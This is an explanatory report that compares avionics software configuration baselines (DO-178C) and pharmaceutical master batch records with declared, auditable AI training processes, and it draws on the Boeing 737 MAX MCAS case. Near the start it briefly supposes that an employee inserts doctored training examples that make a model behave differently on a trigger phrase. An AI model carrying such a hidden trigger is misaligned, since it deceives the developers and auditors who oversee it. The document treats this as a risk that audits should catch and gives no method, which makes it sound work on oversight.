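# Avionics configuration baselines and pharmaceutical master batch records as precedents for declared AI training

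## What is a declared training process, and why compare it with aircraft software and medicines?

A declared training process is a developer's written statement of how it will train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, covering the data, the order in which they are used, the training methods and the checks along the way. The developer fixes this statement before or during training, and an outside auditor compares it with what the developer did. If the two agree, the auditor can sign an attestation, which states that the auditor has checked a specified claim and found it true. AI developers have little settled practice for this, but makers of airborne software and medicines have worked for decades from approved, frozen accounts, with rules for changing them while keeping track of each version.

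A developer might state that it removed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens from the training data, then trained the model to follow a published set of rules, and that nothing else significant went into the training. An auditor asked to sign off on this statement would worry that it could be false in two ways. The company may be deliberately leaving out a data source or a late change of method. Or the company's leaders may be honest but unaware that an employee added doctored examples that make the model behave differently when it encounters a certain phrase.

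Checking a declared training process is part of a wider job that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside experts to verify the leading developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information, including training processes, model internals, records of how a company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They grade the resulting confidence on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at the lowest level work largely from the company's own documents, so it helps if the declaration is fixed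 in advance and the company cannot quietly rewrite it afterwards to fit what happened.

Such an attestation covers how the developer made the model, but not whether the method was good or how the model will behave.

### How a developer trains a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights automatically and repeatedly, so nobody enters them by hand.

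Most of the computation traditionally goes into pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each group of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on smaller, chosen material, such as example answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The reward may come from a mechanical test (such as whether computer code runs), from human judges, or from another model that imitates human judges. During training, the developer saves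 copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to recover from a crash, compare stages or start a new branch.

The people training a model write down the code, the settings, the rules for choosing data and the scoring procedure, and an auditor can read all of these. But the effect of any one document or reward is spread over a vast number of weights, and no one can reliably work backwards from a finished model to a full list of what went into it. Inspecting the finished model can turn up hints, but an auditor needs records made during training to establish its history.

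### The rules for airborne software

The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the standard's history. The first edition dates from 1982 and the second from 1985. The third, DO-178B of 1992, was a complete rewrite. It graded software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on an aircraft, from Level A, with the most rigorous objectives, down to Level E, with none. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee met from March 2005 to November 2011 to produce DO-178C, an update to DO-178B. Holloway (*Making the Implicit Explicit*) writes that for about two decades,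 complying with DO-178B was the primary means of getting software approved for commercial airplanes.

DO-178C is a standard, not a regulation. The law requires aircraft to be airworthy, and the FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another means, but one that uses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The applicant should satisfy every objective for the level of its software, produce the evidence, and make the data available to the FAA on request. The circular covers software for certified aircraft, engines and propellers and for separately authorised equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching document, *AMC 20-115D Airborne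 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

The standard is also more flexible than its reputation suggests. It sets objectives and suggests activities for meeting them, but Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may plan different activities if the certification authority agrees. The applicant writes its own plans, and the authority then holds it to them. A declared training process would work in much the same way, with the developer choosing the method and the auditor checking that the developer followed it.

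### The rules for medicines

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the body of rules for making drugs, and in the United States it is law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs* (1978) contains the core text, which dates from 29 September 1978 and has been amended many times. It sets minimum requirements for methods, facilities and controls. Failure to comply with any of them makes the drug legally "adulterated" and exposes both the drug and the person responsible to regulatory action. The provision makes no exception for a drug that is chemically perfect, so breaking the process is itself the violation. This gives GMP much stronger legal force than DO-178C.

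A companion part, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), sets out the detailed duties for finished medicines. Every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, procedures and finished products, and to review production records for errors. Before a batch leaves the plant, laboratory tests must show that it meets the final specification, which lists the required tests and their acceptance limits. Short-lived radioactive drugs may leave before the sterility results are in. The manufacturer must reject a product that fails, but may reprocess the material and test it again.

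European regulators have their own GMP rules, but they share at least one central idea with US regulators. They adopted the definition of process validation that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 1987, according to the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2016).

### Design work and repeat manufacture

Both systems freeze something in writing, and it is easy to treat them as two versions of one idea. They freeze different things.

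The central instrument in airborne software is the configuration baseline, an approved and recorded set of files, documents and tools that serves as the reference for later work and changes only through a controlled procedure. Engineers establish baselines as the design work produces material to put in them, first for the requirements and later for the code. Nobody could write the final baseline at the outset, because its contents would not exist yet.

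A drug manufacturer works from a master batch record, the approved recipe and instructions for making a medicine at a given batch size. Its name in US rules is the master production and control record. The manufacturer prepares this record before making the product and reuses it for each batch of that size. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a batch as a specific quantity, made under a single manufacturing order in one cycle of manufacture, that the maker intends to be uniform within specified limits. Each batch gets its own record of what the staff did, and a number from which an inspector can determine its complete history.

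Software has almost no equivalent of this second activity. In its guidance on medical device software, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA explains that hardware quality depends on design, development and manufacture, whereas software quality depends mainly on design and development. Manufacturing software means copying it, and a copy is easy to check, so the difficulty lies in getting the original right. The FDA's recall figures fit this account. The agency traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and 192 of those 242 were caused by defects introduced through design changes after the software was first produced and distributed.

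Under this division, a frontier training run, meaning one that produces one of the most capable models of its day, counts mostly as design. The developer normally does it once, using a large share of its computers, and has no reason to make the same model again if the result is good enough. It then loads identical weights onto as many machines as it needs, and anyone with access can confirm that two copies match by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. Two users of the same version of a model are therefore normally using the same weights, whereas two patients taking the same medicine may swallow tablets from different batches, made months apart from different deliveries of raw material.

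The auditor therefore lacks a kind of evidence that drug makers rely on heavily. The Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to derive the limits for material still in production, where possible, from the average and variability of earlier acceptable runs. A model made once has no earlier runs of the same product, so somebody has to argue that smaller experiments and older models are relevant. The consequences of an error also differ, because a manufacturer can recall a bad batch of tablets, which is numbered and limited in extent, while a flaw that enters a single training run is in every copy of the model.

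American drug law offers a closer parallel in its treatment of early-stage products. A drug made for a phase 1 study, the earliest stage of human trials, is exempt from the detailed rules for finished pharmaceuticals, although the underlying statute still applies. The exemption ends once the drug becomes available for phase 2 or phase 3 studies or is lawfully on the market. The full requirements for repeat manufacture therefore apply only after a drug's first trials, whereas a frontier model is released to the public after its one production run.

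Training resembles design only in part. Once a run starts, computers carry out written instructions on listed materials for weeks or months, which looks more like filling a production order than doing design work. Some stages recur, as when a developer applies one fine-tuning procedure to a series of checkpoints or to successive models, and a recipe with a record of each use suits those stages. Training also differs from both design and production in one respect. Avionics engineers can read the code they put under configuration control, and a chemist can say what should be in the tablet, but a model's weights come from a design effort in which nobody wrote them line by line.

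### What "validated process" means

The term "validated process" is exact when applied to medicines, one of the two precedents for declared AI training. The FDA's 1987 definition, as ISPE reports it, asks for documented evidence giving a high degree of assurance that a specific process will consistently produce a product meeting specifications set beforehand. The agency's current guidance, *Process Validation* (2011), covers human and animal drugs and biological products. It extends validation across the whole life of the process, in three stages that cover process design, qualification, and continued verification during commercial production. Manufacturers must gather "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". One run cannot establish this, because consistency can only be shown through repetition.

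DO-178C verifies software against requirements and does not validate a process in this sense. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that, for Level D software, it rests on two premises. The first is that the software's detailed requirements properly implement the requirements that the aircraft system places on it. The second is that the finished code satisfies those detailed requirements. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance appear in a supporting argument, as grounds for confidence in the main one. The developer does not have to show that its process would produce correct software a second time.

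The vocabulary is even more confusing for medical devices, where the FDA uses "software validation" in another sense. It means confirming that the specifications fit the user's needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. The same guidance uses "verification" for the narrower check that the output of one phase of development meets the requirements for that phase. The FDA warns against confusing the management of software validation with process validation for an automated manufacturing line.

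A model trained only once cannot be called the product of a "validated process" in the pharmaceutical sense, and an attestation that used the term would be overstated. An auditor can still attest to conformity, meaning that the run followed the declaration except for the recorded departures. Verification as practiced under DO-178C would be a stronger claim, but it requires something to verify against. Holloway and Graydon stress that the system requirements come from outside the standard, as does the safety assessment needed to ensure that correct software is also safe, and that a developer who starts from bad requirements may implement them faithfully. They add that adopting DO-178C alone would poorly serve a community in which software developers write their own requirements. AI developers mostly do write their own, to the extent that anyone has written down what a general-purpose model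 is required to do.

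## What does a configuration baseline fix in airborne software?

Airborne software passes through several configuration baselines, each of which fixes its contents at known versions. The developer settles its working methods before the work starts, then freezes the requirements, design, code and tests as it produces each one.

Suppose a supplier is writing software for a small cockpit alert. Airliners carry vanes near the nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a bird strike bends the vane on one side, the left and right readings will differ, and the pilots need to know. The software compares the two readings and displays a message when they have differed by more than ten degrees for ten seconds.

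### The plans

Before writing any software requirements for the alert, the supplier prepares five plans and three standards. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists them among the 22 kinds of data that DO-178C describes. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification is mainly for the authority and explains what the software does, how serious a failure would be and how the supplier intends to comply. The other four plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The standards are the supplier's rules for writing requirements, designs and code, and might forbid programming constructs that are hard to test.

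In the system safety assessment, engineers decide how serious a failure would be by considering what would happen if the alert failed to appear when it should, or appeared for no reason. The supplier's programmers do not make this decision. The worst effect sets the minimum software level. FAA staff also decide early how closely they will follow the project, under *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order that governs how they review software.

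At this point nobody has decided in detail how the alert will work. The plans commit the supplier to a way of working, and the authority can object before the supplier has spent much money.

### Requirements, design and code

The engineers start from the aircraft maker's requirement that pilots receive a warning when the vanes disagree. They turn it into high-level software requirements, which specify the ten degrees and the ten seconds, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, including when the timer resets. A programmer writes the source code, and a compiler translates it into executable object code, which the aircraft's computer runs. Other engineers write test cases from the requirements. The requirements, code and test cases are all configuration items, which the developer identifies separately and places under change control.

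*软件配置管理流程 SOFTWARE CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT PROCESS* is an unofficial Chinese and English copy of section 7, on configuration management, of DO-178C, which RTCA sells. Paragraph 7.2.1 requires the developer to give each item an identifier before any other process uses it, and paragraph 7.2.4 requires a new identifier whenever the item changes. A test report therefore has to cite one particular version of the alert's requirements. If someone later changes ten degrees to twelve, the old report still cites the old version, and an inspector can see that nobody has tested the new one.

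Under paragraph 7.2.2, the developer establishes a baseline for every item it wants to use for certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a requirement. The developer keeps the baseline in a controlled library and protects it from change. An engineer who finds a mistake cannot overwrite the frozen file and has to produce a derivative baseline through recorded and approved changes. To keep the credit earned on the earlier baseline, the developer must make the new one traceable to it.

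The developer may add intermediate baselines for its own convenience, but it must define a software product baseline for the finished program. This baseline excludes software that the aircraft's operator may modify, except for the parts that separate that software from everything else. The rules also apply to any supplier that does some of the work, and they last as long as the equipment is in service.

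The configuration management objectives are the same at every software level, but the amount of work varies by item. Tables in the standard's annex assign each kind of data to Control Category 1 (CC1) or Control Category 2 (CC2), depending on the software level. CC1 requires all 13 of the activities below, and CC2 requires six of them.

| Activity | CC1 | CC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give each item and version its own identifier | Yes | Yes |
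| Trace an item to its predecessor and to the related output or process | Yes | Yes |
| Preserve an item's integrity, and change its identifier whenever it changes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect against unauthorised changes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to retrieve the item | Yes | Yes |
| Retain the data for as long as airworthiness rules require | Yes | Yes |
| Establish baselines | Yes | No |
| Report and track problems | Yes | No |
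| Record, approve and track changes | Yes | No |
| Review the effects of proposed changes | Yes | No |
| Report on the status of items, baselines and changes | Yes | No |
| Choose durable storage media, refresh them and keep verified copies | Yes | No |
| Release formally before use | Yes | No |

The record of a test run suits CC2, the lighter category, because nobody should revise it and a repeated test produces another record. Formal approval matters more for requirements, because people do revise them and other engineers build on the result. Even CC2 data, including test records, must be safe from unauthorised changes.

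### The product, its tools and its data

The Software Configuration Index identifies what makes up the software product. For the alert, it would list the exact versions of the source files, the executable and the supporting documents. In the FAA's order, the index is part of the approved type design, the official definition of what the authority has certified. The type design also includes at least the requirements, design description, source code, executable and a summary of how the developer complied. For Level D software, the FAA leaves out the design description and source code.

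A second index, the Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index, identifies the tools and computers the developer used, to help somebody reproduce that environment later. Under paragraph 7.5, the developer identifies the tools used to develop, control, build, verify and load the software, and keeps compilers and similar build tools under at least CC2 controls. A different compiler version can turn the same source code into different machine code, so the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) includes new tool versions among the changes that a change impact analysis should cover.

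The supplier also has to decide whether to write the number ten into the source code or have the program read it from a separate file. DO-178C introduced the term "parameter data item" for data in such a file, which changes what the software does without changing the executable. A manufacturer can then install one executable on several aircraft and use the data to set limits or switch optional functions on and off. But nobody can tell from the executable alone whether the alert will appear.

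DO-178C therefore treats the parameter data item file as a separate kind of data, with its own section on verification, and the developer must release, archive and load it with the same care as the executable. The FAA and EASA both let a developer still working under the older DO-178B keep its existing procedures for such data only if the authority accepted them on an earlier project. Otherwise, the developer must set up new ones that follow DO-178C. A model's weights are also data that determine what a program does.

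### From the archive to the aircraft

An authorized person must release the software before anyone manufactures or installs it. The release must cover at least everything that goes into the aircraft's equipment, including any parameter data files.

Engineers may have to regenerate the executable from the archive years later to investigate an accident or make a modification. They would need the source code, the parameter data, the build instructions and a working copy of the right compiler. Paragraph 7.2.7 requires the developer to prevent unauthorised changes to the stored data and to choose media that deteriorate as little as possible. The developer must also keep duplicates in physically separate archives, in case of a disaster, and verify that the copying process is accurate.

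Technicians can install the software by fitting a factory-programmed memory device or by reprogramming the equipment in place. Part numbers identify the approved version, and the records must confirm that it is compatible with the hardware. For field-loaded software, the FAA expects protection against corrupted or partial loading, a way to verify the part number afterwards, and safeguards against enabling the loading function by accident during flight.

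FAA inspectors check this chain before tests that count towards certification. They confirm that staff took the right files from the library and followed the approved instructions for building and loading them. Before a test on the aircraft itself, inspectors also check that the correct version is installed and starts properly. They can watch the loading or examine the manufacturer's records of it. A usual check is to compare checksums, short digital fingerprints of the files.

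### Why a reviewer can trust a baseline

All of this shows that the software on the aircraft is the software the developer froze. The frozen code could still be wrong, so the baseline also has to contain evidence that the code meets its requirements.

Much of that evidence depends on tracing. DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. A reviewer who starts from the ten-degree requirement should find the code that implements it and a test that exercises it. The reviewer should also be able to trace any piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one may do something nobody asked for.

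These links make it practical to check a large project by sampling. The FAA calls sampling its primary means of assessing compliance. Its first example is following a thread from the system requirements through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the test cases and results. A reviewer can pick any requirement, so a developer who does not know which one has good reason to maintain the links for all of them.

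Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the program run. If some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

DO-178C varies the depth of this analysis with the software level. Suppose that the program displays the message only if the readings have disagreed for long enough, the aircraft is in the air and both sensors are reporting valid data:

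- **Level D** requires no structural coverage, although the developer must still test the software against its high-level requirements.
- **Level C** requires statement coverage, so that every statement runs at least once. A single test in which all three conditions are true could be enough for this piece of code.
- **Level B** adds decision coverage, so that the decision as a whole comes out both true and false. A second test, with invalid sensor data, would achieve that.
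- **Level A** adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This takes four tests here: one with all three conditions true, and three more in which a different condition is false each time.

The extra tests can catch mistakes such as typing "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, which would make the message appear whenever the aircraft is in the air with valid sensor data. The two tests described for Level B would both still give the expected result. The Level A set includes a test with the aircraft in the air and the readings in agreement, in which the message would wrongly appear. That set has only four tests, compared with the eight needed to try every combination, and the difference grows quickly as a decision gets more complicated.

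Quality assurance staff check whether the engineers are following the plans, and DO-178C requires these staff to be independent of the people whose work they assess. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics software, the staff first check the plans against the standard, then check that each phase meets its agreed criteria before the next begins, and finally carry out a conformity review of the finished software.

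The authority also does its own review, but how much it examines varies widely. Reviewers can read documents at their desks, or visit the developer to interview engineers and watch tests. Under the FAA's example worksheets, involvement is low for Level D and medium or high for Levels A and B. The developer's record also counts, so an experienced company with a good score might get only medium involvement at Level A. The FAA may even decide not to take part in a project's liaison process.

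The agency can also delegate reviews to designees, people outside the agency who are authorised to act on its behalf. Some of them work for the manufacturer, which is a plain conflict of interest. The worksheets include a score for a designee's authority, autonomy and independence. Most of the evidence in a baseline therefore comes from the developer's own staff. Outsiders can test this evidence because the developer keeps it in a form they can follow, but they do not redo the work.

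### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what this evidence leaves out. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading.

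*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. The new aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted if the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later.

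The flight recorder data closely match this description. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it, and it moved nose-down again about five seconds after they finished. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and the second nose-down movement also came about five seconds after the pilots' correction. On both flights, the software worked as Boeing had designed it to, but it was using false sensor readings.

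The mistake was earlier, in the safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check the rating, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots faced all of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

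Indonesia's accident investigators reached similar conclusions in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, they found that the decision to rely on a single sensor was based on those incorrect assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, yet "met all certification requirements". AirInsight quotes their conclusion that the "major" rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

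A reviewer who traced the MCAS requirements through to the code and tests could have found every link in order, even though the design was unsafe. The FAA's later review of the aircraft lists three safety issues with the original MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement it could command. All three were features of the design. The chain starts with the system requirements, so checking the code against them would not have exposed these issues.

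DO-178C does link software changes back to the safety assessment. Paragraph 7.2.5 requires developers reviewing a proposed change to consider its effect on the system requirements and to inform the people responsible for system safety. Boeing did a reassessment of this kind after deciding in March 2016 to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator and that the rating did not change, though a reassessment adds little if it repeats the original assumptions.

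The 737 MAX also had an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, much like the one in the example. KNKT found that the alert was not correctly enabled during the aircraft's development, so it did not appear when the Lion Air aircraft flew with a miscalibrated sensor. Tracing and testing are well suited to catching such a fault, because someone can compare the alert's requirement with what the delivered aircraft displays. Discovering the problem with MCAS would have required questioning the requirement itself, for example by giving pilots in a simulator a false sensor reading and every alarm it sets off.

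## What does a master batch record fix in drug manufacture?

A master batch record fixes the ingredients, instructions and tests for making a medicine in batches of one size. It also specifies which results require investigation. Powder differs slightly between deliveries, and some of it always sticks to the machinery, so the record sets in advance how much variation the manufacturer will accept.

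Suppose a company makes tablets in batches of 200,000. Each tablet weighs 250 milligrams, of which 50 milligrams is the drug.

### The recipe

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Master production and control records* requires one person to prepare the master record, date it, and sign it in full by hand. A second person must independently check, date, and sign it. The company must follow a written procedure for preparing these records. If it later changes the batch size, for example to 400,000 tablets, it needs another master record.

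The record gives the product's name, strength and dosage form, the weight of the active ingredient in each tablet, and the tablet's total weight. It also lists every component by a name or code specific enough to indicate any special quality. For example, if the process depends on finely ground lactose, the entry must specify that rather than just "lactose".

The record then lists the weight of each ingredient for the whole batch, all in the same system of units. A 50 kg batch of this tablet might contain 10 kg of the drug, 28 kg of lactose as a filler, 9.5 kg of cellulose to hold the tablet together, 2 kg of a disintegrant to help it break up in the stomach, and 0.5 kg of magnesium stearate, a lubricant that stops the powder sticking to the press.

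The company must also state any calculated excess, meaning extra material added on purpose. FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), the American edition of an international guideline, discourages adding extra drug to make up for what degrades during manufacture or on the shelf. A company that does so should give the amount, the reason and a justification.

The record also gives the theoretical weight of the material at appropriate stages and the theoretical yield, which is what the ingredients would produce if nothing were lost. It describes the containers and packaging and includes a specimen or copy of each label, signed and dated by whoever approved it. Finally, it contains the complete manufacturing instructions, sampling and testing procedures, specifications and any special precautions. For the tablet, the instructions might be to mix everything except the lubricant for 12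 to 18 minutes, then add the lubricant and mix for another 2 to 4 minutes.

### Room for variation

Two clauses in the rule allow some flexibility in the recipe. The first permits "reasonable variations" in the amounts of components, provided the master record justifies them. For example, if a delivery of the drug is only 98% pure, 10 kg of it contains 9.8 kg of the drug, and the tablets would be slightly weak. The master record can include an instruction to weigh out more of an impure delivery and reduce the lactose by the same amount, so that the total stays at 50 kg. The people who approved the recipe have already considered this adjustment, so nobody has to improvise one during production.

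The second clause requires the master record to state a minimum and a maximum percentage of the theoretical yield, and the company must investigate any batch that falls outside them. Because the company has to choose these limits before it knows how a batch will turn out, it cannot look at a poor result and then decide that the result was normal.

### What happened to one batch

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires each batch record to start with an accurate reproduction of the master record that someone has checked, dated and signed. Staff then document each significant step, recording the dates, the main equipment, the specific lot of each ingredient, the weights used, the samples taken and the test results. They also keep specimens or copies of the labels and note their inspections of the packaging area before and after use.

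For each significant step, the record identifies the person who did the work and the person who supervised or checked it. If a machine did the work, the record identifies whoever checked it. According to GMP News' *Which Records must be kept according to FDA´s cGMP Guide*, staff must document the work as they do it, and must record and justify any deviation from the written procedures. If the company keeps its master records on a computer, it must ensure that only authorised people can change them.

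One batch of the tablet might look like this:

| Entry | Master record | This batch |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10.0 kg, adjusted for measured purity | 10.2 kg, from a delivery that is 98% pure |
| Lactose | 28.0 kg, adjusted to keep the total at 50.0 kg | 27.8 kg |
| First mixing | 12 to 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Mixing with lubricant | 2 to 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Powder after mixing | 98% to 100.5% of 50.0 kg | 49.6 kg (99.2%) |
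| Finished tablets | 95% to 101% of 200,000 | 194,600 (97.3%) |

The batch is 5,400 tablets short of the theoretical yield. The 0.4 kg of powder that went missing during mixing would have made 1,600 tablets. The other 3,800 were lost at the press, where staff discard tablets while they adjust the settings and take others for testing. Both yields are within their limits, so the company has nothing to investigate.

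A batch of 186,000 tablets, by contrast, would be 93% of the theoretical yield, and the company would have to find out why, even if every tablet it tested was perfect. Somebody may have spilled powder, or 8,000 tablets may be in a container with the wrong label. A batch of 206,000 would be just as worrying, because 50 kg of powder cannot make that many tablets of the right weight. Perhaps the tablets are too light, or some were left in the press from the previous product.

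The yield check can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but it cannot identify the cause. It relies on staff entering true figures.

### Who releases the batch

Before a batch leaves the company, the quality control unit must review and approve all the batch's production and control records, including those for packaging and labelling. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* requires this review to determine whether staff followed all the approved written procedures. A batch that passes its laboratory tests still needs the review.

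The company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, and any failure of the batch or its ingredients to meet a specification, even if patients already have the medicine. The investigation must extend to other batches and products that may share the problem. If the company finds that a delivery of lactose was contaminated, it can search its batch records for every product made with lactose from that delivery. GMP News reports that companies must keep these records for at least a year after the batch expires.

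European Union law also makes a named individual responsible for each batch. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a "qualified person" must certify in a register that each production batch satisfies the law. Inspectors must be able to consult the register for at least five years.

Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the qualified person certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorisation, the licence that describes how the company will make and test the product. Before certification, the batch must stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another approved site.

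The annex lists 21 points that the qualified person must ensure are met before certifying a batch. For example, the records must be complete, the test results must meet the specification, and the company must have documented the supply chain of the active substance and audited the sites involved. One person could not do all of this for every batch, so the qualified person may delegate these tasks and rely on the company's quality system, but should have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

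A qualified person's certificate resembles an auditor's attestation because someone signs a specific claim about how one batch was made. Unlike an outside auditor, though, the qualified person works for the manufacturer or importer. For imported medicines, European law requires more than this signature. Each batch must also undergo a full set of tests in a member state, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

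GMP News' *EU Pharma Package* reports that the final text of a new EU directive repeals the one that created this duty. The reform still sets conditions for becoming a qualified person, according to GMP News' *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. In *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the European Medicines Agency expects the new laws to enter into force in 2026, with a transition period until 2028.

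### Designing the process

All these people check the batch against the master record, so a bad master record would lead them to approve bad tablets. The company therefore has to show that mixing for 12 to 18 minutes produces good tablets, which it does through the three stages of process validation in the FDA's 2011 guidance.

In the first stage, process design, the company starts by identifying the tablet's critical quality attributes. These are physical, chemical, biological or microbiological properties that should stay within an appropriate limit, range or distribution to ensure the desired quality. For the tablet, they would include the amount of drug it contains and how well it dissolves.

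A critical process parameter is a setting whose variability affects a critical quality attribute, so the company should monitor or control it. Mixing time is an example. If staff stop too early, some tablets will contain more of the drug than others. If they mix for too long after adding the lubricant, which repels water, the tablets may dissolve too slowly.

Engineers can find an acceptable range for each setting by varying it while holding the others constant. The FDA's edition of Q8 calls this a proven acceptable range and warns that a combination of such ranges does not constitute a design space. A design space is a set of combinations of inputs and settings that the company has shown to provide assurance of quality. Settings can interact, so two values that are each acceptable on their own may be unacceptable together.

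Q8 illustrates this with two unnamed parameters of granulation, which clumps powder into larger grains. The aim is for more than 80% of the tablet's drug to dissolve in a test. When the first parameter is 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. Each parameter's limits depend on the other's value, so the full design space has a curved boundary.

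If a curved boundary is awkward to put in instructions for the factory floor, a company can choose a smaller rectangular region, with the first parameter between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1. Every combination in this region works, and staff can check each setting separately. However, the rectangle excludes some acceptable combinations, such as 46 and 1.4.

The company proposes the design space and the regulator approves it. Working within the approved space does not count as a change to the process, but leaving it normally starts a regulatory procedure. A company can therefore gain some freedom by showing that it understands its process, or it can decide that the necessary experiments are too much trouble and keep the process fixed.

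Most of these experiments use small equipment, so the company has to argue that the results apply to the full-size plant. Q8 suggests describing the design space in terms that do not depend on scale. For instance, if stirring can damage a product, the company could limit the shear rate (how strongly the liquid is sheared) instead of the stirrer speed, because the same speed can have a very different effect in a larger tank.

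The FDA describes the first commercial master record as a key output of this stage. Early experiments generally do not have to follow GMP, but the company should document them well enough to explain its decisions later.

### Testing the process at full scale

The second stage, process qualification, tests whether the design works in the real factory. The company first checks that the equipment is properly installed and performs as required across its operating ranges, including when staff stop and restart it. It then makes full commercial batches with the usual staff, procedures and materials.

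Before making the qualification batches, the company writes a protocol that specifies the conditions, the tests and the expected outcomes. It takes more samples than in routine production. A tablet maker, for example, might measure the drug in powder from 20 places in the mixer instead of the usual six. If some results look wrong, the company should not exclude them without a documented scientific reason. It has to complete this stage successfully before it starts selling the medicine, but it can then sell the qualification batches if they are good enough.

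The FDA allows a limited exception for products such as drugs for rare diseases, which a company may make too seldom to wait for the whole series. The company can release a batch before completing the protocol, but the batch must still meet its release criteria, and the company should monitor it closely once patients have it. The FDA expects this to happen rarely, and the company cannot draw a conclusion about the process until it completes the full protocol.

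Before the FDA's 2011 guidance, manufacturers typically showed that a process worked by making three consecutive commercial batches that met their quality standards. Three good batches provide only a little evidence that the next one will be good. The guidance sets no fixed number of batches and instead recommends taking enough samples to provide statistical confidence about quality within each batch and between batches. The company can combine those results with what it learned during process design.

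The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the company makes the product. Staff collect data on materials, settings and finished tablets, and analyse the trends. Suppose the tablet's yield falls from 97.3% to 95.2% over 30 batches. Every batch is above the 95% minimum, so none triggers an investigation on its own, but the trend suggests that something in the press is wearing out. The FDA warns against overreacting to individual events, because even a well-controlled process has some variation.

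All three stages require someone to have decided what a good tablet is. Without that decision, repeating a process many times cannot validate it.

### When tests cannot fully describe the product

The FDA considers testing inadequate by itself even for ordinary drugs. Many tests destroy the tablet, so a company can test only a small sample of each batch and must rely on the process for the rest. But a chemist can at least identify the drug in a tablet and measure how much of it there is.

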